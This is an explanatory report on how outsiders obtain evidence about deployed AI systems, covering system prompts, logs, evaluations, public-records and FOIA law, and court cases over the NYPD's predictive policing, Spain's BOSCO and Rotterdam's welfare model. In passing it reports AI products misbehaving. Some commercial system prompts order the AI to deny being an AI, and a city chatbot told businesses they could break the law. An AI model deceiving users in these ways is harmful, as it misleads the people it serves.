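# Information requests to AI vendors: what unions, auditors and public buyers can obtain and what it proves about deployed systems

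## What outsiders ask for and what each answer can show

Many employers and public agencies now run AI systems they did not build. To find out how such a system behaves, outsiders such as unions, auditors, journalists and public buyers usually have to ask the vendor or the organisation that runs it. What they learn depends on what they ask for, whether they can check the answer, and whether anyone has to answer.

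Suppose a city housing office puts a chatbot on its website to tell applicants for subsidised flats who qualifies, which papers to bring and when the deadline is. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on real people. It bought the chatbot from a software firm, the vendor, which built it on a language model trained by another company, the developer. Three requesters want to know whether the chatbot treats applicants correctly: a union whose caseworker members deal with people the chatbot has misinformed, an auditor from a firm the city hired to report on the service, and the procurement officer who must decide whether to renew the contract.

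### The parts of the chatbot

The vendor may well reply with facts about the language model, since developers publish those. But applicants never deal with the model alone. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) define a model as the trained artefact and a system as the result of building that model into a specific application, with an interface, data and filters. The same model can be used in many systems with quite different risks.

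Suppose an applicant with two children asks what the income limit is for a household of three. The model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, that produces text in response to text. Its training data probably did not include this year's limits for this city, so a correct answer has to come from another part of the system.

Before the applicant's question, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the vendor or the office has written and that applicants do not see. Here, it might tell the chatbot to answer only housing questions, keep answers short and refer anyone who mentions an appeal to a phone line. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. About 40 percent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against the user, such as an order never to admit to being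 an AI. Careful training of the model does not prevent this. *Position is Power* (2025) found that demographic details produced more biased descriptions of people when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message. So if the housing office adds each applicant's age or nationality to the system prompt to personalise the answers, a test that puts those details in the question could miss the resulting bias.

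The income limit comes from the retrieval data. Software searches a store of the office's web pages and leaflets and pastes the closest matches into the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If last year's leaflet is still in the store, the applicant may get last year's limit even though nothing is wrong with the model.

Retrieval can also weaken behaviour that the developer trained into the model. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that even a safe model with safe documents could give unsafe answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found that the effect depended on the documents when they put harmful questions to five fairly small open models. When one document contained the answer, all five models gave more harmful responses than they did without documents.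 Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 6.4 percent of the questions accurately to 41.3 percent. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave harmful responses at about the same rate as without documents or less often, while Qwen-2.5-7B still gave clearly more. Housing applicants rarely ask such questions, but if the developer measured how often a model refuses improper requests without the office's documents, that figure may not hold when the office adds them.

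Filters screen a system's inputs and outputs. A filter that blocks talk of violence might cut off an applicant who writes that she is fleeing an abusive partner, even though the office may give applicants like her top priority.

Settings that seem minor can also change how well a deployed system works. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, the programming assistant of the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the weights. One lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Another added a line to the system prompt to make replies less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, that line hurt the quality of the code, and the company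 withdrew it after four days. Anthropic admits that its own evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. An outsider with a model card has little chance of finding a fault that a developer with full access to its own product missed for weeks. Code around the model can do as much damage. In July 2025 the company xAI blamed extremist posts by its chatbot Grok on an update to code upstream of the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

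Finally, results depend on the people who use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 participants. Three language models working alone identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9 percent of test scenarios, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group that used whatever source it liked. The models were old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), and newer ones may do better, but neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failure. An applicant who doesn't mention that her mother lives with her will get the limit for the wrong household, however good the chatbot is.

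The deployed system is the model together with its prompt, data, filters and settings, as it runs for real users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to these surrounding parts that leave an audit out of date even though the model has stayed the same. Judging the system by the model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe in use. Some facts about the model carry over to the system better than others. If the model is poor at Somali, for example, a prompt is unlikely to fix that, though the vendor could add a translation service.

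### Five things to ask for

Documentation includes the model card, in which the developer describes the model, its tests and its limits, as well as the vendor's manuals, the system prompt and the office's configuration notes. The developer, the vendor and the office each hold some of these documents. Together they can support claims about which model the vendor meant to use, for what purpose and under which instructions. In the housing case the system prompt is probably the most useful document, but companies seldom disclose it. Lin and colleagues accept part of the companies' reason, that secrecy makes the product harder to attack, and propose that independent auditors review prompts in confidence.

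Evaluation results are scores from tests on set tasks. The developer has them for the model, the vendor may have them for the chatbot, and the office has them only if it ran an acceptance test or obtained a copy. A score can support a claim about how well one configuration did on specific questions on a specific date. Broader claims are risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

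Logs record what the chatbot received and answered, with times and versions. Whoever hosts the chatbot, often the vendor, holds them. They can support claims about what happened to actual applicants, such as that the chatbot gave 200 people the wrong income limit in March, but only if someone who knows the rules has checked the answers.

Query access is the ability to send the system questions and read its replies. The office and the vendor control this access unless the chatbot is open to the public. It supports claims about how the system answered the questions the tester chose, at the time of the test.

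The developer of a closed model normally keeps the weights even from the vendor, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. Whoever has the weights can run the model under any prompt and study its inner workings. There are several levels of access between having the weights and only being able to send queries. Weights are the most closely guarded of the five items, and they can support claims about the model. But they don't include the system prompt or the leaflets, so they would do little to settle whether applicants get the right income limit.

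### Being told, being shown and testing

A procurement officer asks a vendor whether its chatbot states income limits correctly. If the vendor replies that it does in 98 percent of cases, the officer has a claim but no evidence for it. The vendor could instead provide evidence by sending the test questions, the chatbot's answers, the marking scheme, the date and the version. Or the officer could test the chatbot with 200 new questions written with a caseworker. People call all three "transparency", so a requester who asks for transparency will tend to get whichever takes the vendor the least work.

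Financial auditors distinguish between inquiry, inspection and reperformance. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees them. Inquiry means asking a company's staff, and it cannot by itself support a conclusion that a control works. Inspection means examining records, whose reliability varies with their source. Reperformance means independently carrying out a procedure that the company's staff has already performed. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. The comparison with AI is inexact in one respect, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day, while a column of figures always adds up to the same total.

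A case from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, illustrates how far a vendor's claim can differ from test results. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, about as good as a coin toss. The agency alleged that the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any such claim, but the duties the agency lists do not include giving that evidence to customers.

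New York City provides a real example similar to the housing office. In 2023 it launched a chatbot for business owners, promising "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The Markup, a news outlet, tested the chatbot by asking it questions. It answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances, and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. The reporters needed no permission for this test because the chatbot was public. The Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams conceded the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online. The city took it down only under the next mayor, by February 2026, after he had singled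 it out as a way to save money.

Testing also has limits. The reporters established that the chatbot made serious errors, but not how many landlords had received the voucher answer, which would require the logs. Their findings also became partly outdated. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) notes that the city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. If a vendor sets up a special copy for the tester, the results apply only to that copy unless someone can establish that the disclosed model and configuration are the ones in use.

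Evidence shown by a vendor has a different weakness, because the vendor chooses what to show. The PCAOB standard requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or the company's controls over it, before they rely on it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar check in AI audits above the most basic level, where the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations to confirm that the developer ran them as described. An auditor cannot do this without the questions and answers behind an evaluation report, so even a forty-page report that omits them only tells the reader what the vendor claims.

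### Where a right to ask comes from

Public-records law, also called freedom-of-information law, lets members of the public request records that a public body holds. All the requesters, as well as journalists, can use it to request records from the housing office, but it usually does not bind a private vendor directly. It covers existing records, with exemptions such as the one for trade secrets. A requester may therefore obtain the contract or a test report delivered to the office, but generally not a chance to test the chatbot.

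Labour law in many countries obliges an employer to inform staff representatives, and sometimes to consult them, about technology that changes their members' work. This gives the union a right against the office, but the right covers the treatment of applicants only where that affects the caseworkers' jobs. Data-protection law gives rights to individuals. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, an applicant can ask for a copy of the personal data the office holds about her, which could include her own conversation with the chatbot. The union has no such right to everyone's conversations.

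The procurement officer is potentially the strongest requester of the three, because a contract can grant whatever the parties agree to, including logs and testing. The officer has most of this leverage before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale. The auditor depends on the same contract. The city can share its own files with the firm it hired, but the vendor has to share its files only if its contract with the city requires it.

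Outsiders can get everything else only if the vendor or the developer consents. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators of leading AI systems get only the access that ordinary users have, and that they depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Companies can attach conditions even to ordinary access. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their experiment because asking them its harmful questions would have broken the terms of service.

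| Requester | Public-records law | Labour and data-protection law | Contract | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Yes, against the office | Yes, on members' work; individuals for their own data | Only if a collective agreement provides it | Possible |
| Auditor | Yes, though a hired auditor seldom needs it | No special right | Yes, if the city's contract with the vendor includes audit | The usual route for auditors whom no customer has hired |
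| Procurement officer | Seldom needed for the office's own records | No special right | Yes, as far as the office negotiated it | For whatever the contract leaves out |
| Journalist | Yes, against the office | Only for the journalist's own data | No | Possible; a public chatbot is open to questions anyway |

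## How public-records law treats requests about algorithms

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives access to the records of federal agencies, and each state has its own law for state and local bodies. A request to the city housing office would fall under state law. The details vary, but officials everywhere work through much the same questions: whether the law applies to the body, whether the body holds the record, whether staff can find it from the description, and whether an exemption allows them to withhold it. If the requester sues, a court reviews their answers.

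For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs that governments used for purposes such as bail, policing and child protection. They wanted enough information to judge what policy choices the programs contained, how well they worked and how fair they were. In almost every case they did not get it. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm, a child-welfare screening tool, and substantial detail about how its designers had built it. The biggest obstacle was that agencies often had no records explaining the program, because their staff had never written any or asked the vendor for them. Agencies also made overbroad claims of trade secrecy.

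### Who holds the record

Some requests fail because public-records law does not cover the body that receives them. The law generally does not cover private vendors, and several of the courts that Brauneis and Goodman approached said that it did not cover them either. In *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*, a suit by a watchdog group, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit (DOGE) said in a status report that it had preserved the requested records but would release none because it did not consider itself an agency under FOIA. Requesters can sometimes get around this by asking an ordinary agency that worked with the unit.

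An agency covered by public-records law only has to release records it has. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), these are records that the agency created or obtained and that it controls at the time of the request. *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) concerned the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The agency had a right to get the data from the researchers but had never done so, and the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not require it to get the data for a requester.

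Suppose a federal housing agency has a contractual right to the logs of a chatbot that a vendor hosts. If nobody at the agency has ever downloaded the logs, a journalist would probably fail to get them under FOIA. Congress extended FOIA in 2007 to records that a contractor keeps for an agency for the purpose of records management, but a vendor that keeps logs to run its own product can argue that this is not records management. British law goes further, because it treats a public authority as holding information that someone else holds on its behalf.

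FOIA covers only existing records, so a requester cannot make an agency explain a chatbot's answer if no written explanation exists. California's public-records law excludes software that its state and local agencies have developed, so an agency may refuse to release a program it has. In Europe, requesters have won a ruling on source code in Spain and obtained a trained model from the city of Rotterdam.

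An agency that buys access to a closed language model will rarely have the weights or the training data. It should have the contract, invoices and emails with the vendor. It will have the system prompt if its own staff wrote it, but perhaps not if the vendor did. It may also have a privacy or impact assessment. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to complete impact assessments for "high-impact" uses of AI, so a requester can ask for those assessments specifically, and a reply that none exists is also informative.

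Contracts seem to be among the easier records to get. In June 2025 American Oversight asked several federal agencies for their contracts and correspondence with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for their rules on the company's access to personal data. It sued five of the agencies the following April. According to the complaint (American Oversight, 2026), the tax agency had by then supplied 619 redacted pages in response to the part of the request about contracts, and the other four had supplied nothing. A contract can show what an agency bought and what the vendor promised, but not how the product works in use.

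Agencies also hold their employees' conversations with chatbots. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations it had obtained from the department of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year, the Washington State cities of Everett and Bellingham released thousands of pages of officials' ChatGPT conversations to a local public-radio and television reporter. Officials had used the chatbot for work such as drafting policy documents and replies to residents. Such records are direct evidence of what people asked a system and what it answered, which most documentation does not provide. They do not show what an official did with the answer, and agencies can release them only if someone has kept them.

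The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know a chatbot's prompts, training data and programming, because together they determine its output. It compares this to the public's right to know which people helped make a policy. That may be a good argument for changing the law, but under present law it works best for the prompts, which an agency is most likely to have.

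### Describing the record

A requester has to describe records well enough for staff to find them with reasonable effort. This is harder for algorithms than for building permits, because an outsider may not know what a tool is called, which office runs it or whether anyone saves its output. New Scientist first asked for all of Kyle's ChatGPT history. The department refused because the history mixed personal and official use, then granted a narrower request for the exchanges he had in his official role.

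American Oversight's request is a useful template. It named the officials whose emails it wanted, set a start date and listed six search terms, including the names of the company, its founders and its products. It put contracts in a separate item, which the tax agency could answer while still searching for emails. A union could be just as specific about the housing chatbot by asking for the system prompt in force on a certain date, the contract with its attachments, and any acceptance test, instead of "all records about AI".

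Even a precise request may go unanswered. In summer 2025, Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, asked four federal agencies for records about their use of AI, including the "inputs and outputs" of any AI that the government's personnel office had used in reclassifying federal jobs. In their answer to the resulting lawsuit, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the agencies admitted that they had not decided on the requests when the nonprofit sued. They also argued that the requests were improper to the extent that they were unduly burdensome or failed to describe the records reasonably. Agencies routinely raise these defences, but the defences are stronger against a vague request.

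### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 is the FOIA exemption that most often applies to vendors' material. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, many courts required evidence that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, at least when a company had to submit the information. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), where a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's food-stamp sales. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary.

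An AI vendor can often meet that standard because it routinely keeps its test reports and configuration private and can ask for a promise of confidentiality in the contract. But it cannot easily claim confidentiality for facts it has put in a sales brochure. The exemption also covers only information that comes from outside the government, so a requester has a better chance of obtaining an agency's own findings than the vendor's. If the housing office tested the chatbot with 200 questions before accepting it, the office produced those results itself, although it might still have to remove passages that reveal the vendor's confidential information.

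The foreseeable-harm test, which Congress added to FOIA in 2016, may limit the exemption further. Even if an exemption covers a record, an agency may withhold it only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Judges disagree about how the test applies to business information. Some have treated the loss of confidentiality as harm in itself, which means the test adds little to *Argus Leader*. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), however, the federal appeals court in New York required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Under that reading, an agency that withholds a chatbot's error rate needs to explain how a competitor could use it, not just that the vendor wanted it kept secret. Agencies may also cite the Trade Secrets Act to withhold some of this material, since it makes it a crime for federal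 officials to disclose certain business information without legal authority.

A vendor can also go to court itself. Federal agencies generally have to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and to consider its objections. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can file a "reverse-FOIA" suit to stop it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed such suits, in which courts review the agency's decision under general administrative law. Companies can also join a requester's case. After the Department of Agriculture lost to the South Dakota newspaper and decided not to appeal, a supermarket trade association took the case to the Supreme Court and won.

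State law can make it harder for vendors to block disclosure. When the ride-hailing company Lyft tried to stop Seattle from releasing data about its trips, Washington's Supreme Court held in 2018 that even if the data were trade secrets, Lyft could get an injunction only by showing that release was clearly not in the public interest and would do substantial and irreparable damage. An unsuccessful suit can still delay release for months or years, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

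### The New York police case

Law-enforcement records may also be exempt from disclosure. FOIA's Exemption 7 protects several kinds, including those that would reveal investigative techniques, or guidelines that could help people evade the law. State laws have similar exemptions. New York's covers criminal investigative techniques except routine ones, and the New York City Police Department (NYPD) relied on it when the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, requested records about predictive policing in June 2016.

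Public purchase orders showed that New York City had paid Palantir more than $2.5 million since 2012, according to the Brennan Center. The center asked the NYPD for records on predictive policing, which uses data on past crimes to forecast where new ones are likely. It requested contracts, vendor emails, policies and audits, along with the input data, algorithm and predictions of any such program. About two weeks later, the NYPD refused the entire request. When the center appealed, the department added trade secrets, computer security and internal opinions to its reasons. It released its first documents only after the center sued.

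By then the department had disclosed that one of its own officials, Evan Levine, had developed the program it was using. It had earlier given three vendors' products a 45-day trial and bought none. It argued that publishing the code or the weights of Levine's variables would let a skilled programmer reproduce the police's predictions from public databases. It also claimed trade secrecy on the vendors' behalf. An official swore that the vendors had expected secrecy and signed non-disclosure agreements, and the department warned that disclosure would deter future vendors.

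In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), Justice Barbara Jaffe of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, rejected the trade-secrecy claim. She found that the official had offered no facts about how valuable or closely guarded the information was. New York law required proof that release would injure a vendor's competitive position, and she found that the agreements did not provide it. She dismissed the fear of losing future vendors as speculation. Under *Argus Leader*, a federal agency with the same agreements would have a considerably better chance of withholding what the vendors had given it.

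| What the Brennan Center wanted | Result in December 2017 |
|---|---|
| Emails with the three vendors | Release, with only social security and telephone numbers removed |
| Levine's notes | Release |
| The program's past predictions | Release up to six months before the decision, without sensitive details such as server locations |
| Summary of the vendors' trial results | The judge would read it in private before deciding |
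| Crime data that went into the program | Refused; the institute had to file a new request |
| Algorithm and code | Withdrawn by the institute |

The institute was refused the crime data because it had asked for it, in place of the algorithm and code, only in its final written reply, too late for the police to respond properly. Outsiders could use the predictions to show which neighbourhoods the program had picked out, but without the input data they could not rerun the program or work out why it had picked them.

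The vendor emails had some value even though the police built their own tool. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, the lawyer who filed the request, told The Intercept (2018) that they would help show what the department had wanted to accomplish. The Brennan Center says the documents arrived piecemeal over two years of litigation. Another department with a good expert might do better in court, because Jaffe rejected the computer-security argument for lack of expert evidence and said little about the exemption for investigative techniques. But requesters have since won a similar case. Seitz reports in *NYPD ordered to release documents on facial recognition use* that a judge ordered the department to comply with a request about facial recognition at the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests.

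### Prompts as internal deliberation

More recent disputes concern what officials type into AI systems. FOIA's Exemption 5 protects, among other things, the advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, so that they can speak candidly. Democracy Forward asked the federal housing department, HUD, how a DOGE team there used AI to find regulations to cut. HUD withheld more than 100 documents, according to Lauren Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The department claimed the exemption covered AI prompts and "deliberative AI input".

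HUD's position has some merit, because a prompt such as "list the housing rules we could repeal" may reveal what an official is considering as clearly as a note to a colleague would. But the privilege exists to protect frank discussion among officials, and the prospect of publication will not make a chatbot's answers less frank. HUD could reply that it might make officials less frank in their prompts. Harper points out that agencies do not have to use the privilege even where it applies, and that HUD cited no precedent for extending it to prompts. The foreseeable-harm test also applies here. HUD states in a report on its handling of requests that its response letters confirm it has considered the test. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that such confirmation is not enough in court, where agencies must explain specifically how releasing the material in question would do harm.

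The argument for withholding is much weaker for a system prompt in use. The housing office's instruction that anyone who mentions an appeal be sent to a phone line already determines how the office treats applicants, and courts have long refused to let agencies use this privilege to withhold policies they have adopted. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether either kind of prompt is exempt.

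Two lawsuits by the nonprofit Democracy Forward could lead to such a ruling. One, against HUD and the State Department, seeks records on AI proposals to repeal housing rules, the screening of student visa holders' social media, and the use of AI to assess federal workers. Democracy Forward's page on the case, *FOIA Lawsuit*, lists no step after the complaint. Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* (2025) reports that the other suit, against the personnel office, HUD and two more agencies, was filed on October 1, 2025. In September 2026, the legal group Democracy Defenders Fund sued the Defense Department on behalf of The War Horse, a news outlet, for records on senior military officials' use of generative AI. The group announced the suit in *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

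### What a lawsuit produces

In a FOIA suit, the agency has to justify each refusal, and the judge decides without deferring to the agency. Judges can read the disputed records in private, as Jaffe proposed to do in New York. More often, the agency first produces a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the exemption claimed for it.

Such an index can be useful even if the agency releases nothing. Protect Democracy, another nonprofit, sued for the text of a voluntary scheme under which AI companies would let the government review models before release. On October 30, 2026, the government said that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt. But its index listed a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*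 (2026). Protect Democracy now knows that a written framework exists and which exemptions it has to contest. One of them, Exemption 5, covers internal government documents and will be harder to defend if the government has already given the text to AI companies.

Few requesters can afford to go that far, and waiting is a poor alternative. The federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department averaged 171 days to complete even a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A vendor may change a chatbot's model or prompt several times in that period, so asking for every version between two dates is safer than asking for the current one.

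Democracy Forward sent dozens of requests to more than fifteen agencies for records including prompts, outputs, test results, validation studies and source code. Its report *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* says that most of the requests have had no meaningful response. The records it did obtain are mainly about plans and intentions. A guide from the government's procurement agency urges other agencies to use AI to review their policies. Records from the Department of Veterans Affairs confirm that it used AI to pick out guidance for repeal, but the department has not disclosed which tools it used or how staff prompted them. HUD released a presentation on SweetREX, an AI tool for cutting housing rules. FedScoop reports that the presentation described eliminating a rule as "the default case" when staff reviewed the tool's recommendations. This is important evidence of how HUD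 meant its staff to use the tool, but it does not show how often the recommendations were legally sound.

Readers can't always tell whether a released record concerns AI. HUD also gave Democracy Forward an email about spreadsheets that marked sections of regulations for elimination. The email credits the analysis to "the system". Democracy Forward infers that the system involved AI, partly because HUD found the email in a search for AI records.

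## Source code in Spain and a trained model in Rotterdam

BOSCO is a program that decides who gets Spain's *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. In September 2018 Civio, a Madrid nonprofit that does journalism and sues for public information, asked the energy ministry for BOSCO's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Civio lost in two courts before winning in Spain's highest. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), dated 11 September, orders the government to hand over the code.

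### What BOSCO does and where it went wrong

A household qualifies for the discount if its income is below a limit, which depends on family size and can rise for reasons such as a disability. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension. Applications go to an electricity company, which enters the household's details in BOSCO. The program checks them against government databases and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements. The company has to follow that result. The result includes a reason only when BOSCO cannot complete the check, so a rejected applicant does not learn which requirement she failed.

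*The social value of the freedom to study source code*, published by the free-software campaign group FSFE, gives figures for the discount's first years under BOSCO. Existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. Close to 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. The government had also tightened the rules, and many people may never have applied, so these figures do not prove that the program was faulty. Civio had itself warned that nearly two million households would miss out unless the government explained and simplified the process.

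Individual cases were better evidence. In 2018 Civio and Spain's market regulator launched an online tool that let people check whether the rules entitled them to the discount and compare the result with BOSCO's answer. Rejected applicants began to contact Civio. One, according to FSFE, was a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. She was entitled to the discount as a pensioner even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO turned her down.

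Civio established the errors from design documents, without seeing any code. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* explains that the documents, obtained after months of appeals, showed how the system worked and where it went wrong. In court, Civio said that BOSCO wrongly refused widows the discount and demanded from large families a consent that the rules did not require.

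### Seven years of refusals

Civio asked for the technical specification, the results of the tests that checked the program against it, the source code then in use, and any other document that explained how the program worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the authority that reviews such refusals. The ministry then argued that disclosure would endanger security, personal data and the state's intellectual property. It also claimed that source code was not public information, because a program was neither "content" nor a "document".

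In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property. It rejected the security argument because the ministry had given no reasons for it. The ministry supplied a functional analysis, which described what the program did and how, and a second document listing the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

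Civio sued for the code. The first court ruled in December 2021 that the two documents already showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly. The court overlooked that a specification records only what the designers wanted. It can show that they misread the law, as it did with the widows, but it can't show that a programmer typed the wrong income limit into the code.

The same court accepted a security argument that the council had not. A government IT official reported that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach applicants' data, such as their income or whether they were victims of domestic violence, and might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state security body, advised that publishing source code makes any program's weaknesses more severe. An appeal court, the Audiencia Nacional,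 upheld the refusal in April 2024. Civio had to pay 3,500 euros of the state's legal costs for the two defeats.

Late in the first case, Civio also asked for only the part of the code that decides who gets the discount. The court refused to consider this request because it was not in Civio's original claim. The New York judge had similarly refused the Brennan Center's late request for crime data. It is safer for a requester who might accept part of a program to say so at the start.

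### What the Supreme Court decided

Spain's transparency law covers "contents or documents" in any format. The Tribunal Supremo had no doubt that this includes software developed by an agency, which California's law does not cover. The court still had to decide whether any of the Spanish law's exceptions justified keeping BOSCO's code secret.

Civio argued that copyright did not apply because Spanish copyright law excludes legislation and official decisions, and it saw the code as legislation translated into a programming language. The court disagreed, finding that BOSCO was a tool for checking legal requirements and that copyright covered it like any other program. But under the transparency law, an authority can apply an exception only where it is justified and proportionate, after weighing the harm from disclosure against the interest in access.

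The court gave copyright little weight. It reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, whereas the state was not competing in a market and had written BOSCO itself because electricity rules required it. A mere risk of misuse was not enough to keep the code secret. The government could reduce that risk with conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or a signed promise to use it only for the stated purpose.

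Both parts of this reasoning limit how much the case helps other requesters. A vendor that licenses its fraud-detection software to fifty cities could show a commercial loss that the Spanish state could not. It could also rely on the separate exception for economic and commercial interests, which the government did not invoke for BOSCO. And if an agency imposes confidentiality, a requester may be able to check the code but not publish it, so other programmers could not confirm the findings. The court gave these conditions only as examples, and its order to the government contains none.

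On security, the Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it accepted that disclosure carried some risk. But it objected that those courts had not weighed the risk against anything. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program. If that warning were enough to refuse a request, nobody could obtain source code, and the exception would become absolute, which the legislature had not intended. The code also contained no applicants' data. The judges added that outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, during the pandemic.

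This answer is convincing against a general warning but less so against a specific one. An agency would have a much better case than the ministry did if it could show that its code exposes a particular weakness it cannot quickly repair. An agency that uses its code to detect fraud would also have a better case, because knowing the rules may help people evade them. BOSCO, by contrast, applies criteria that the state has already published in its laws, so nobody gains an unfair advantage by reading them as code.

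The court found a strong interest in access because BOSCO decided automatically on a social right of people in need, gave them no reasons, and would repeat any error across many applications. There was also no independent authority supervising such programs. A functional explanation was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the law.

Civio has claimed that the ruling "now applies to any, any algorithm or programme" that public bodies use and that affects citizens. This goes further than the judgment, under which transparency may "sometimes" require access to source code. Agencies will presumably argue that their own program only advises an official, or gives reasons, or has a supervisor. FSFE points out that the precedent binds only in Spain. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer went to court for the source code of the parliament's debate-streaming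 app and lost. French law has treated source code as a government document since 2016, but French courts have still blocked some releases.

### Whether Civio has the code

At the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, the government had still not delivered the code, according to Civio's management report for that year. Civio made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, describes a 25,000-euro grant to Civio from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation. Civio is using the money to record which public bodies fail to comply with the ruling and what excuses they give, and to prepare new requests about algorithms in social security and employment services. Vink's description, dated August 2026, mentions no handover of BOSCO's code.

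Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* publishes the case files, including the functional analysis and the list of test situations, but not the source code or any findings from it. So everything the public knows about BOSCO's errors still comes from applicants and from the documents the Transparency Council ordered released in 2019. The lawsuit has set a precedent, which Civio has had translated into English for use elsewhere, but it has not yet revealed anything new about the program.

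Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted 324 decisions in favour of requesters that central government bodies had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level. Even if the code were delivered promptly, it might not be the version a requester needs. Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use, but the court's order refers to the code of BOSCO without specifying a version. Civio would need the old version to explain the early rejections, while a current applicant would need the new one.

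### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017, Rotterdam used a program to score people on welfare by how likely they were to be breaking welfare rules, and the city investigated those with high scores. The program applied no published rule that a reader could compare with the law. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city later developed it. Rotterdam suspended the program in 2021, the same year the city's audit office warned that it could lead to biased results.

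Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, was then requesting systems of this kind from public bodies across Europe. It asked Rotterdam for the code, the list of variables, the city's evaluations, the trained model and its training data. Rotterdam was unusually open, and Lighthouse published the results with the magazine WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), alongside reports by Dutch partners.

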